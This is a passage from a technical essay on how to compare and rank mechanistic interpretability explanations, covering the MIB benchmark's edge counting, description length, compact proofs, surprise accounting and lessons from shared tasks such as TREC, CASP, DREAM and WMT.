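MIB converts every circuit into edges. Mueller and colleagues treat a node as equivalent to all of its outgoing edges, and part of a node as the same fraction of each of those edges. They call the resulting size the weighted edge count:

$$|\mathcal{C}| = \sum_{(u,v)\in\mathcal{C}} \frac{|N_u \cap N_{\mathcal{C}}|}{|N_u|}$$

Here $N_u$ is the set of neurons in component $u$, meaning the individual numbers in its output vector, and $N_{\mathcal{C}}$ is the set of neurons in the circuit. Dividing by the number of edges in the whole graph gives a percentage.

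In GPT-2 small, an attention head sends its output to the MLP block in its own layer, to every later layer, and to the logits. Each later layer has 37 inputs, which are the separate query, key and value inputs of its 12 heads and the input of its MLP block. A head in the first layer therefore has $11 \times 37 + 2 = 409$ outgoing edges, while a head in the last layer has 2. If a circuit contains only 96 of the 768 numbers in the first-layer head's output, they count as $409 \times 96/768 \approx 51$ edges.

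So the number of edges a head takes up depends on its depth. MIB's smallest circuit is limited to 0.1% of the edges, or about 32. All 12 heads of the last layer fit into it, but no head from an earlier layer does, because even a head in the second-to-last layer takes up 39 edges.

By this count, the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues listed for indirect object identification (IOI) amount to about 3,640 edges, or 11% of the graph. Conmy and colleagues' edge version of the same circuit has 1,041 edges, or 3%, so the circuit is 3.5 times as large when described as heads.

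It makes sense for a list of heads to have a higher weighted edge count than a list of edges, because it leaves every signal from those heads intact and so rules out less of the network. But a list of heads is also a shorter and simpler claim, which the weighted edge count doesn't reflect.

Mueller and colleagues think this accounting is probably why node-level methods score badly in MIB. NAP-IG, the node-level counterpart of EAP-IG, has a worse CMD than the input version of EAP-IG on every model and task they tested. On IOI with GPT-2 small, NAP-IG's CMD is 0.27 and the input version of EAP-IG's is 0.03.

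Node-level methods still lead in two columns of Arad and colleagues' CPR table for the shared task, both for multiple-choice questions. On Gemma, NAP-IG scores 1.71 and the best edge method 1.70, too small a difference to be meaningful with 50 test questions. On Llama the gap is large, 1.87 to 1.22. But NAP-IG's CMD there is 0.33, while plain EAP's is 0.09, so NAP-IG finds circuits that outperform the model but reproduce its behavior poorly.

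These two cases don't show a coarse explanation outperforming a fine one, either. Mueller and colleagues ran their "node" methods on single neurons, because one whole component would exceed the smallest size limits and leave several circuits empty. A neuron-level circuit is finer than an edge-level one in that an edge carries a whole vector, but coarser in that a selected neuron reaches every later component. MIB has no baseline that selects whole heads.

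### What the test leaves intact

A researcher can test a circuit, here a set of edges, in two ways. An edge-level test keeps only those edges and replaces the activations on all others. A source-level test keeps every outgoing edge of any component that contributes at least one edge to the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares the two tests on the word-copying task in five Pythia models. Accuracy was higher under the source-level test, by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest.

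The paper measured the 85-point difference in an extreme case, the core edges shared by all five word-frequency conditions, which are an incomplete circuit in the largest model. Those edges alone give about 12% accuracy, and restoring the other outgoing edges of the same components raises it to about 97%. The full circuits for that model already reach 88% in the edge-level test, so a source-level test could add at most 12 points.

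Still, a source-level test is easy to exploit. GPT-2 small has 157 components that send signals: the input embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. Someone could submit one outgoing edge from each, about 0.5% of the graph. The test would then keep every edge in the network and give the submission a perfect score.

A source-level test is the right one for a claim about nodes, because a list of heads doesn't specify which of their connections matter. The comparison becomes unfair when a study counts only a few edges but its test keeps many. MIB avoids this by counting, for each node, all the outgoing edges that its test leaves in place. Other studies often have this problem. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, most work on circuits tests whole components even when the search selected individual edges.

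### Labels, computing time and freedom in the map

Two explanations can also score differently because one method had more supervision. For example, the leaderboard for MIB's variable track lists distributed alignment search (DAS), a supervised method, alongside unsupervised sparse autoencoders.

Computing time differs by much more. Exact edge patching needs more than 30,000 runs per prompt in GPT-2 small, while the input version of EAP-IG needs 5 and the activation version needs 60 (5 per layer). Mueller and colleagues gave exact patching fewer examples because it is slow, and they mention this as a possible reason for its poor results on Qwen. If so, the ranking partly reflects how much data each method got. They also did not tune their variable-track baselines exhaustively, so a new team that spends weeks on tuning has an advantage unrelated to its method.

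Searching more locations can raise a score without improving the explanation. Suppose a team tests 64 combinations of layer and token position on 50 input pairs, and the true interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 70% at every one. If the results are independent, the best of the 64 will score about 84% by luck. A team that tested only one location would score about 70%. Mueller and colleagues searched a few token positions at each layer for all their baselines, which keeps those baselines comparable with each other, but other entrants may search wherever they like.

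Explanations also differ in how flexible their alignment maps are. Activation vectors in Llama's residual stream contain 4,096 numbers, so a mask over the raw dimensions consists of 4,096 yes-or-no choices, whereas 16 DAS directions contain 65,536 real numbers. MIB scores both by IIA alone, although an unrestricted map could make any algorithm fit.

Organisers could fix the number of labelled pairs, the number of runs and the places to search. They could also rank methods that use labels separately from those that don't. A benchmark would still need a common unit for deciding how much to penalise a flexible map relative to a simple one.

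### Description length

Statisticians have long compared models of different complexity by description length. The idea is to count the bits needed to write down the model, add the bits needed to correct its predictions, and prefer the smallest total. For an explanation $E$ with alignment map $A$, tested on $T$ interventions, the total is

$$L = L(E) + L(A) + \sum_{i=1}^{T} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i},$$

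where $p_i$ is the probability that $E$ gives to the result that actually occurred. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, and a confident wrong one costs a lot.

Naming $k$ units out of $n$ takes $\log_2 \binom{n}{k}$ bits if every choice is equally likely beforehand. By that measure, the 26 heads of the IOI circuit take about 95 bits and the 1,041 edges about 6,700. This reverses MIB's order, in which the list of heads is 3.5 times as large as the list of edges. Both measures are reasonable, so a benchmark that rewards small explanations could favor either list, depending on which measure it uses. A better code would shorten the edge list by first naming the components involved and then choosing edges among them, but it would have to save over 98% of the bits to match the list of heads.

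The numbers in this example are invented. One explanation lists 5 of a network's 100 nodes, which takes 26 bits to specify. Another lists 20 of its 1,000 edges, which takes 138 bits. A user with the node explanation gives the right outcome a probability of about 80% each time, a loss of 0.32 bits per prediction. With the edge explanation, the probability is about 92% and the loss is 0.12 bits. The edge explanation is 112 bits longer but saves 0.2 bits per prediction, so it makes up the difference after about 560 predictions.

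Suppose the edge explanation also includes the claim that one direction in a 768-number vector holds a variable. Writing down that direction with 4 bits per number takes another 3,072 bits.

| Predictions | Nodes | Edges, no map | Edges with map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58 bits | 150 bits | 3,222 bits |
| 1,000 | 346 bits | 258 bits | 3,330 bits |
| 20,000 | 6,426 bits | 2,538 bits | 5,610 bits |

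With the map included, the edge explanation needs about 15,900 predictions to break even with the node explanation. If the node explanation needed the map instead, the edge explanation would be ahead from the first prediction. If the organisers required 8 bits per number, the break-even point would rise from 15,900 to about 31,300, even though the network and the explanations would be the same.

Autoencoders make it even harder to decide how much to penalize an explanation for its size. A dictionary of 32,000 directions for Llama's vectors contains 131 million numbers, too many for any single task to justify. But the same dictionary serves every task at that layer, so the benchmark could fairly divide the penalty among them. The penalty for each explanation would then depend on how many tasks the benchmark happens to include.

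The organisers also choose the number of predictions. In the example without a map, a test with 500 cases favours the nodes and one with 600 favours the edges. The cases must also differ enough to count separately, because a thousand near-copies of one prompt would make any extra detail look worthwhile.

Description length has to include how well an explanation predicts the effects of interventions. Méloux and colleagues classed description length and the related Bayesian information criterion (BIC) with metrics that compare only ordinary outputs, and those metrics did not reliably distinguish valid explanations from broken ones. When two mechanisms produce the same ordinary outputs, their predictions score equally, so the shorter mechanism wins even if it's wrong.

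### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, judge an explanation by what someone can prove with it. They trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP blocks, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They examined the weights and found that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Its attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by 1.

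To turn this explanation into a proof, the researchers write a program that takes a network's weights and calculates a lower bound on its accuracy. They also prove that this bound never exceeds the true accuracy. The program assumes that any part of the network the explanation leaves out performs as badly as it could. A good explanation should give a high (or "tight") bound with little calculation. The explanation's units don't matter as long as someone can write the program.

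The simplest program needs no explanation and runs the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs. A shorter one uses the fact that the network consists of separate paths. Gross and colleagues prove that if the network is right on certain simpler inputs, with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the full input, so the work grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. "Subcubic" programs avoid checking every combination of three numbers by using the explanation of what the head attends to and copies.

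| Program | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Subcubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| Subcubic, without one refinement | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% | $2^{13}$ |

Unexplained dimensions are the free parameters that someone would still have to measure if the explanation's structural assumptions were right. Gross and colleagues built 102 such programs and found that the shorter ones tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. The explanation's accuracy also mattered. One group of programs treats the attention pattern as depending only on the size of the number attended to, and in networks where this was closer to true, the bounds were tighter for the same amount of calculation.

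Later work used the method to compare a coarser explanation with a finer one. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks that learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the rotations of a shape. It argues that two earlier explanations missed much of the networks' internal structure, and gives a more detailed one. Proofs based on the new explanation worked for a large share of the networks, and many of the networks where they failed did not fit the explanation. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), the more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound at the same proof length.

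The score depends partly on who writes the proof. The proof in the last row of the table omits a refinement that splits a quantity into its average and its deviations before bounding each part. Adding it doubles the guaranteed accuracy without changing the rounded compute or the number of unexplained dimensions. A benchmark would therefore measure the proof-writer's skill along with the explanation. It also could not score a list of attention heads that came without an account of what they compute.

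Scale is a worse problem. Small errors in different parts of a network usually partly cancel, but a proof has to allow for the possibility that they add up. When Gross and colleagues simplified three matrices separately, the worst-case error of the matrices' product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* shows the same growth across layers. A crosscoder is an autoencoder that reconstructs the activations of many layers from one shared set of features, and the paper derives a general recipe for turning one into a proof. If $\varepsilon^{l}$ is the error bound after layer $l$, $K^{l}$ the most that the layer can magnify an error, and $\delta^{l}$ the new error it introduces, then

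$$\varepsilon^{l} \le K^{l}\,\varepsilon^{l-1} + \delta^{l}.$$

If every layer can double an error and adds 0.01 of its own, the error bound after 12 layers is $0.01 \times (2^{12} - 1) \approx 41$. In the paper's experiments, the method gave meaningful bounds for single MLP layers, but not for a whole model.

The recipe has still helped improve the features. Part of $\delta^{l}$ comes from several features acting on the same neuron, so the researchers added a penalty for this during training. The penalty raised the strongest feature's share of the input to a neuron from 30% to 80%, but it also increased reconstruction error by 20%.

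### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which is unrelated to the ARC science questions in MIB, supported the work on compact proofs but doubts that proofs will ever cover large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that the main obstacle is proving the absence of structure. Nobody has been able to prove that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, for example, but people expect it because no one has found a pattern that would make it false. ARC wants to allow the same kind of reasoning in explanations of networks. A heuristic explanation starts from the assumption that parts of a network are unrelated, and its conclusions can change when somebody points out a relationship.

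ARC scores such an explanation by adding the number of coincidences or free choices in it to how surprising the behaviour remains once the explanation is known, both measured in bits. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, with two halves that read the same eight inputs and a final gate that joins them. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations.

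| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also: the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also: each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so each of the 256 results in the second row has a surprise of $\log_2(1/0.75) \approx 0.415$ bits. In the last row, one half is the negation of the other, and a statement or its negation is always true.

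In the third row, the finer explanation adds 15 bits of detail and removes 15.08 bits of surprise, so it is hardly better than the coarse one. Another 7 bits of detail then remove all the remaining surprise. A benchmark that compared explanations before this last step would suggest that the extra detail isn't worthwhile. Researchers who work with fine units could therefore reasonably object to any fixed penalty per unit.

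Unlike ordinary description length, surprise accounting explains a particular circuit. If we only had to compress the 256 results, we would choose the rule "always output TRUE", which is shorter than any row in the table but doesn't describe the gates.

The main weakness is the choice of what counts as a coincidence. The final OR gate contributes 1 bit because ARC assumes that an AND gate was equally likely and doesn't count the bits needed to specify which gate is meant. Specifying one of the 15 gates would add almost 4 bits. For a neural network, nobody has settled which alternatives to assume, so two careful people could give the same explanation different totals.

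ARC's later work also suggests that the method is far from use on language models. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of test networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, which ARC still considers challenging. A talk on the centre's research, *Low probability estimation*, describes a more practical standard, the "matching sampling principle". This is the conjecture that if random sampling can estimate a quantity, a method based on the network's structure can estimate it at least as well. For a network that is right 90% of the time, 1,000 random runs give its accuracy to within about 1 percentage point (one standard error), so an explanation would have to do as well with the same amount of computation. This standard needs no per-unit penalty, but it tests an explanation on one number, such as the average accuracy, and different mechanisms can produce the same number.

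### Shared interventions and missing predictions

The most direct comparison would test every explanation on the same list of interventions on the network, kept secret until the explanations are submitted, and count correct predictions. Nobody would need to convert heads into edges or write a proof. However, a coarse explanation implies no prediction for many fine interventions.

The treatment of these gaps matters a lot, as an illustrative test of 1,000 interventions shows. The experimenter replaces the output of whole heads in 400 of them, the signal on single edges in another 400, and a single direction in a vector in the remaining 200. An explanation in terms of heads gives predictions for only the first 400, and 380 are right. An explanation in terms of edges also covers whole heads, since replacing a head's output means replacing the signal on all its edges. It gives 800 predictions,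 with 360 right for heads and 320 for edges. Guessing that the output won't change is right 60% of the time for every kind of intervention.

| Way of scoring | Heads | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage (share of interventions with a prediction) | 40% | 80% |
| Accuracy where there is a prediction | 95% | 85% |
| Accuracy on the 400 that both cover | 95% | 90% |
| Missing predictions count as wrong | 38% | 68% |
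| "No change" fills the gaps | 74% | 80% |

Counting gaps as errors penalizes the head explanation for its level of description, which isn't a fault under the theory of causal abstraction. Beckers and Halpern's model of three voting groups isn't wrong just because it has no variable for a single voter. But if there were no penalty for gaps, a team could score 100% by submitting predictions for only the ten easiest interventions.

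A benchmark should therefore report coverage alongside accuracy, and also compare explanations on the interventions that both cover. If the organisers need one number, the best option is to fill in a simple guess wherever an explanation makes no prediction, because a team then gains only from predictions that beat the guess. The same rule works with description length, where each gap adds the number of bits needed to encode the outcome using the guess. That is about 0.97 bits per case if the guess assigns a 60% probability to "no change" and "no change" is right 60% of the time.

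The mix of interventions still affects the result. With 960 replacements of whole heads and 40 of single edges, the head explanation would win by 912 correct predictions to 896, even if its gaps counted as errors. Reporting results separately for each kind of intervention would keep the organisers' mix from deciding the winner.

A benchmark's own rules can also reduce coverage. MIB, for example, drops pairs in which the model gets an answer wrong. Qwen answers all the original multiple-choice questions in the public test set correctly, but only 52% of those where random letters replace A, B, C and D. An IIA score for Qwen on pairs with random letters therefore describes at most about half of the cases, and the leaderboard doesn't show this.

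### One score or a frontier

Every measure so far has at least two parts: size and accuracy, proof length and bound, or coverage and accuracy. Organisers can combine the parts into one score, or publish them all and mark the Pareto frontier, which is the set of entries that no other entry beats on every part.

A single score makes progress visible and stops every team from choosing the measure on which it does best. It also forces the organisers to state how they weigh size against accuracy, whereas readers of a frontier make the same trade-off privately and perhaps inconsistently. A frontier can also leave many entries to choose between. If 20 entries have unrelated scores on two measures, about 3.6 of them will be on the frontier on average. With four measures, such as size, accuracy, coverage and computing time, the average is 11.

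The weighting behind a single score can be hard to justify or even to notice. MIB already reduces results at nine circuit sizes to one area, and its leaderboard also has a column that combines models and tasks. To keep one task from dominating, Mueller and colleagues pass each score through a sigmoid function, which maps it to a value between 0 and 1, before averaging. A CMD of 0.03 becomes 0.51 and a CMD of 0.45 becomes 0.61, so circuits that reproduce the model almost perfectly end up only a tenth of a point from circuits that reproduce it badly.

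A single score can also hide the circuit sizes at which a method works. EAP-IG is MIB's strongest baseline overall, but MIB's scores mostly reflect large circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares EAP-IG with ACDC on small circuits. In the largest Pythia model, ACDC's circuits contain about 3% of the edges and reach 88% accuracy. EAP-IG's circuits reach 2% at the same size and 60% with five times as many edges. The tasks and measures differ from MIB's, so the results don't contradict each other, but MIB's ranking alone would be a poor guide for someone looking for a small circuit.

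*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to measure both the accuracy and the simplicity of any explanation of a mechanism. A tighter bound usually takes a longer proof, so it is natural to compare explanations by the frontier between tightness and length. A frontier seems right for explanations in general, because the best trade-off depends on how they will be used. In the illustrative example with nodes and edges, the nodes are better for someone who needs 100 predictions and the edges for someone who needs 10,000. A benchmark could publish the frontier together with the break-even point of 560 predictions, so that users could choose the better explanation for their purpose.

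A frontier still needs an agreed unit of size. Measured by MIB's edge count, the 26 heads of the IOI circuit are larger than the 1,041 edges, so the heads would not be on the frontier if the edges were also more accurate. In that case, measuring size in bits would put both explanations on the frontier, because the heads are much smaller in bits. The organisers could plot the same entries against both units with very little extra work, and if an entry stayed on the frontier in both plots, its place would not depend on the choice of unit.

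## What did earlier shared tasks achieve, and where did they go wrong?

Other fields have also had competing methods and no agreed way to rank them, and several responded by holding regular contests. In this approach, called the common task method, organisers publish shared data and a scoring rule, set a deadline, and keep the test answers hidden until everyone has submitted. The 2025 BlackboxNLP shared task applied the method to circuits and causal variables.

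The method comes from US research on speech and language. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces it to Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the US military's research agency, in the mid-1980s. Funding for AI had dried up by then, and Wayne restarted it by emphasising evaluation. According to *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019), no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time. A 2011 talk abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science says the original motive was to guard against fraud. The most important effects may have been faster communication between researchers and lower barriers for newcomers.

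### From naval messages to web search

The Message Understanding Conferences (MUC) began in 1987 with a problem that interpretability researchers would recognise. Several groups had software for extracting facts from naval messages, but each recorded the facts in its own format, and there was no formal evaluation. According to Grishman and Sundheim's *Message Understanding Conference*, the organisers had fixed this by 1989. Every system had to fill in the same form, which had ten slots for details such as the type of event, the time and the place. People filled in an answer key by hand, and the organisers scored each system on precision and recall. Only groups that submitted results could attend the conference.

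The common format made the systems comparable, but preparing for the test soon took up much of the research effort. In 1993 one task had 47 slots and more than 40 pages of instructions, and most participants worked on it for six months. The best system reached 57% recall and 64% precision. Grishman and Sundheim report that much of the work was specific to the task, and that it was unclear how much the underlying technology had improved. Most systems relied on matching local patterns of words.

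For the sixth conference, in 1995, the organisers tried to encourage deeper methods by testing what happened inside the systems. They planned three tests: which phrases refer to the same thing, which dictionary sense each word has, and how the parts of a sentence relate grammatically. They knew that these tests presumed how a system ought to work, and that better systems might work differently. Mueller and colleagues took the same risk in MIB when they chose the carry digit as the variable to look for in models doing addition.

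Volunteers then tried to write the answer keys and had trouble with all three tests. The dictionary's distinctions were too fine to apply consistently, and almost every new sentence construction raised questions about grammar. The organisers kept only the test of which phrases refer to the same thing, and 7 of the 16 participants entered it. Fifteen entered the much simpler task of finding the names of people, organisations and places. Most of them scored above 90% on both measures, and a couple of systems became commercial products. The contest worked best on tasks where annotators could agree on the right answer without first agreeing on a theory of language.

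The best-documented evidence that shared tasks speed up progress comes from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started in 1992. The organisers supplied documents, search queries, and judgements of which documents were relevant to each query. The first TREC collection had about 750,000 documents, while the largest popular collection until then had about 12,000.

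*Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) cites an experiment in which researchers tested each year's improvements on the original 1992 collection. Most systems improved significantly between 1992 and 1997, and the SMART system improved by an average of 20% to 25% a year. The collection stayed the same, so easier questions can't explain the gains, but some of them may come from tuning to familiar data.

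Rowe and colleagues used a survey to estimate TREC's effect, because the experiment doesn't show what would have happened without TREC. Respondents estimated that people could find information more than twice as fast with the web search engines of 2009 as with those of 1999, and credited TREC with 32% of the improvement. Rowe and colleagues also calculated a benefit of $3.35 to $5.07 for every dollar spent, based on the value that researchers placed on TREC's resources. But NIST commissioned the study, and nearly all the US respondents had used TREC's material, so these figures are weak evidence for the size of the effect.

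Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, praised TREC but told Rowe and colleagues that it mattered less to web search from the early 2000s, when its collections no longer kept up with those of search companies. MIB, whose largest model has 8 billion parameters, could also lose influence if it falls behind the models people use.

### Predicting a structure before anyone has published it

In the early 1990s, several groups seemed to be making rapid progress in predicting a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids, but their methods did poorly in real applications. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues explain in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that some of the successes may have been "postdiction", because the researchers already knew the structures they were predicting.

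John Moult and others founded CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) in 1994. Every two years, laboratories provide the sequences of proteins whose structures they haven't published, and in some cases haven't finished determining. Teams predict the structures, and assessors compare the predictions with the measured structures without knowing which team made which prediction.

The usual score, GDT-TS, gives partial credit. An assessor lays the predicted structure over the measured one and finds the percentage $P_d$ of amino acids that lie within $d$ ångströms of their true position (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre):

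$$\text{GDT-TS} = \tfrac{1}{4}\,(P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8)$$

If the four percentages are 30, 60, 80 and 90, the score is 65. A score near 20 means the prediction is roughly random, and a score above 95 means it is as accurate as a model built from experimental data.

CASP didn't guarantee progress, and scores hardly improved overall between 2002 and 2016. They rose later because of deep learning and better use of evolutionary data, and in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold2 reached a median score of 92.4. CASP contributed by making both the lack of progress and the later improvement hard to dispute.

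Even so, one assessor remarked in 2020 that the team with the best predictions had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. Lupas and colleagues had X-ray data for a protein whose structure they had failed to solve for almost a decade. They could solve it easily with AlphaFold2's prediction, while the other teams' predictions had too many local errors to be of much use. Nobody had known the structure beforehand, so AlphaFold2's prediction could not have come from a leaked answer.

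CASP depends on two conditions that don't hold for explanations of neural networks. First, a laboratory can eventually measure a protein's structure, but no measurement reveals the right circuit for GPT-2 small, because several explanations may predict the same interventions correctly. Second, CASP entrants can't check their predictions before submitting them, but anyone with a model's weights can run experiments similar to the official tests in advance, even if the organisers hide the test inputs.

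Second, a team can win CASP without understanding how proteins fold. Lupas and colleagues regard the objection that a solution implies understanding as a matter of semantics. That is reasonable if biologists mainly need the structure, but the purpose of a mechanistic explanation is to help people understand the network. Church and Hestness worry that the machine learning literature is becoming "a giant leaderboard" where publication depends on numbers rather than insight. This would be especially harmful in a contest for explanations.

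CASP attracted 110 research groups in 2024, and its organisers have been good at changing the test when it stops being informative. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, found that predictions for most single proteins were probably as close to the measurements as experimental error allows, but predictions for RNA were still very poor unless a related structure was known. For the 2026 round, CASP chose categories where deep learning has yet to succeed, such as antibodies bound to their targets (CASP, 2026).

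CASP introduces new categories as pilots. *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024* explains that the assessors of three pilot categories in 2022 each tried their own measures and software, and that the organisers built the recommended ones into the system for the next round. This approach would suit interpretability, where nobody yet knows which measures should be permanent.

### Many imperfect maps of one gene network

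The DREAM challenges in biology resemble circuit discovery more closely. Proteins called transcription factors switch genes on and off, and a gene regulatory network is a graph with an edge from each factor to every gene it controls. Entrants receive measurements of gene activity and work out the edges from them.

In DREAM5, the 2010 network challenge, each team submitted a ranked list of edges, much as teams do in MIB's circuit track. *ComHub* reports that there were 35 participants and that a list could contain at most 100,000 edges. *TIGRESS*, one entrant's account, says the organisers waited until after the deadline to reveal that one data set came from a simulation and others from real organisms, the bacterium *E. coli* and a yeast. Teams therefore couldn't tune their methods to a known answer.

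Marbach, Costello and colleagues (2012), in *Wisdom of Crowds for Robust Gene Network Inference*, found that no method was best on every data set, but a combination of all the methods did well throughout. The combination averages the ranks that the methods give each edge. If three methods rank one edge 10th, 40th and 400th, its average is 150, and it falls behind an edge ranked 100th, 110th and 120th. Because an edge needs broad support to rank well, an error peculiar to one method does less damage. According to *Data- and knowledge-based modeling of gene regulatory networks*, combined predictions in an earlier DREAM round had already matched the best individual ones, even when the combinations included weak entries.

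Marbach and colleagues used this approach to build networks of about 1,700 edges each for two bacteria, and estimated that about half the edges were right. They then tested 53 previously unobserved edges in the laboratory, and the results supported 23 of them. These tests were valuable because scoring against known edges alone would count every new discovery as an error, as it did with ACDC's extra heads in GPT-2 small.

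Systems that combine several methods have since also done well in other shared tasks. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026) reports that a Chinese team took several first places in the 2026 CASP round with a system that runs several prediction engines and selects among their results. In BlackboxNLP 2025, the hybrid ensemble had the highest circuit performance ratio (CPR), although it matched the full model no more closely than the baseline did.

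Combining circuits may be less helpful than combining gene networks. Averaging assumes the methods all look for the same edges and make different mistakes. If a model has redundant routes and two circuits differ only in which one they include, an average might keep half of each route, or keep both routes and lose the simplicity of a single circuit.

Averaging also can't correct an error that every method makes. *Assessment of Network Inference Methods* examines five networks of 100 genes from a DREAM challenge. In each network, between 32 and 78 edges were missed by every submission examined. Between 56% and 86% of these edges were impossible to infer from the data.

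More experiments help only up to a point. In a later challenge, teams had a limited number of credits for simulated experiments to find three missing links in a network. *Network topology and parameter estimation* reports that no team found more than one link and all the teams together found two. Interpretability researchers can experiment more freely, because they can intervene on a neural network as often as their computers allow. But even unlimited experiments of one type may not identify a single answer, as happened with the 159 alignments in the XOR network.

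*Statistical modeling* (2020) discusses the same difficulty in the social sciences. A contest to estimate causal effects is harder to score than a contest to predict outcomes, because outcomes eventually become known, but nobody can observe what would have happened to the same person without the treatment. The organisers have to add assumptions or use data from a randomised trial. For neural networks, the models from Tracr and InterpBench can take the place of the trial, if we assume that a method that succeeds on them will also succeed on ordinary models.

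DREAM also had a sensible rule for naming winners. In the 2008 round, the organisers compared each entry with random predictions, and a best performer had to be better than chance and clearly ahead of the rest. *Towards a Rigorous Assessment of Systems Biology Models* gives the example of a p-value ten times lower than the next team's. Sometimes several teams qualified. Under a similar rule, most of the differences between the leading entries in BlackboxNLP's circuit track would probably count as ties.

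### Ranking the scores themselves

WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, runs a contest called the metrics task for programs that score translations automatically. WMT collects translations from many systems and has people rate them. Teams submit programs, known as metrics, that score the same translations, and the organisers rank the metrics by how well they agree with the human ratings. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs of translation systems that a metric puts in the same order as the human raters. Ten systems make 45 pairs, so a metric that matches the human order on 36 of them has a pairwise accuracy of 80%.

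The task produced strong evidence against BLEU, the field's standard score, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation. Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2022) found in *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* that metrics based on neural networks agreed with human experts much better than BLEU did, and told researchers in the subtitle to stop using it.

However, the result depends on who provides the ratings. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues asked professional translators to mark the errors in translations that WMT's usual raters had already scored. The professionals ranked the systems quite differently, and some automatic metrics agreed with them better than the original raters did. Earlier rounds could therefore have penalized a metric for ranking systems more accurately than the raters did.

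Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) showed in *Tangled up in BLEU* that a few unusually bad translation systems can make a metric look reliable, because almost any metric ranks them below the rest. Interpretability researchers would make the equivalent mistake if they validated a faithfulness score by checking that it ranks real circuits above random ones.

A metrics task for interpretability could take CPR, circuit-model distance (CMD), interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) and Causal Abstraction Error (CAE) as its entries, and could start with the ten systems that Méloux and colleagues assembled. The organisers would need networks with known mechanisms to check the metrics against, because human ratings would measure how convincing an explanation sounds. Someone who knows both languages can tell whether a translation is right by reading it, but nobody can do this with a list of attention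 heads.

### Earlier contests over interpretability methods

Before circuits became popular, many interpretability researchers worked on input attribution, which scores each pixel or word by its importance to a network's output. Attribution methods for images usually produce a heat map, and for years researchers judged these maps partly by whether they looked sensible.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checked whether the heat map changed. They also checked whether it changed when the network was trained on randomly shuffled labels. A map that stays the same can't be explaining what the network learned. Plain gradients passed, but Guided Backpropagation, a popular method that produces sharp, attractive maps, was largely insensitive to the weights in the higher layers. Its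 maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network.

The test showed that some popular methods were unsuitable for explaining a trained model. It could not rank the methods that passed, since a method's map can change with the weights and still be wrong. A similar check would be useful in MIB's variable track, where a flexible enough map could score well even on a network with random weights.

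Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) tried to rank methods in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. If a method has found the important pixels, deleting them should lower the network's accuracy. But deletion also produces images unlike any the network saw in training, which could lower its accuracy by itself. Hooker and colleagues therefore deleted those pixels from both the training and test images, then trained a new network and measured its accuracy. They called this remove and retrain, or ROAR.

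Several widely used methods, including plain gradients and integrated gradients, did no better than choosing pixels at random. Some methods that average many noisy versions of a heat map did much better. The test is hard partly because images are redundant. With 90% of the pixels deleted at random, a retrained network still classified over 60% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

Retraining avoids testing a network on inputs unlike its training data, but the score then describes a new network, which may use information that the original ignored. Suppose a network recognises boats only by the water around them. A correct attribution method marks the water, but after its removal the new network can learn to recognise hulls, so accuracy barely falls and the method scores poorly. ROAR is therefore better at measuring which pixels contain information about the label than which pixels a particular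 network used. Ablation tests of circuits involve the same trade-off, since they keep the original network but can put it into states it never normally enters.

Casper, Bu and colleagues (2023) avoided the question of importance in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted 12 trojans in an image classifier, flaws that made it give a chosen wrong answer when a picture had a certain patch, visual style or object. They then tested whether tools helped people identify these triggers. The 16 attribution methods they tried often failed to highlight the trigger, even in images that contained it. Tools that generate new images to reveal what a network responds to were more suitable, because users don't already need a picture of the trigger.

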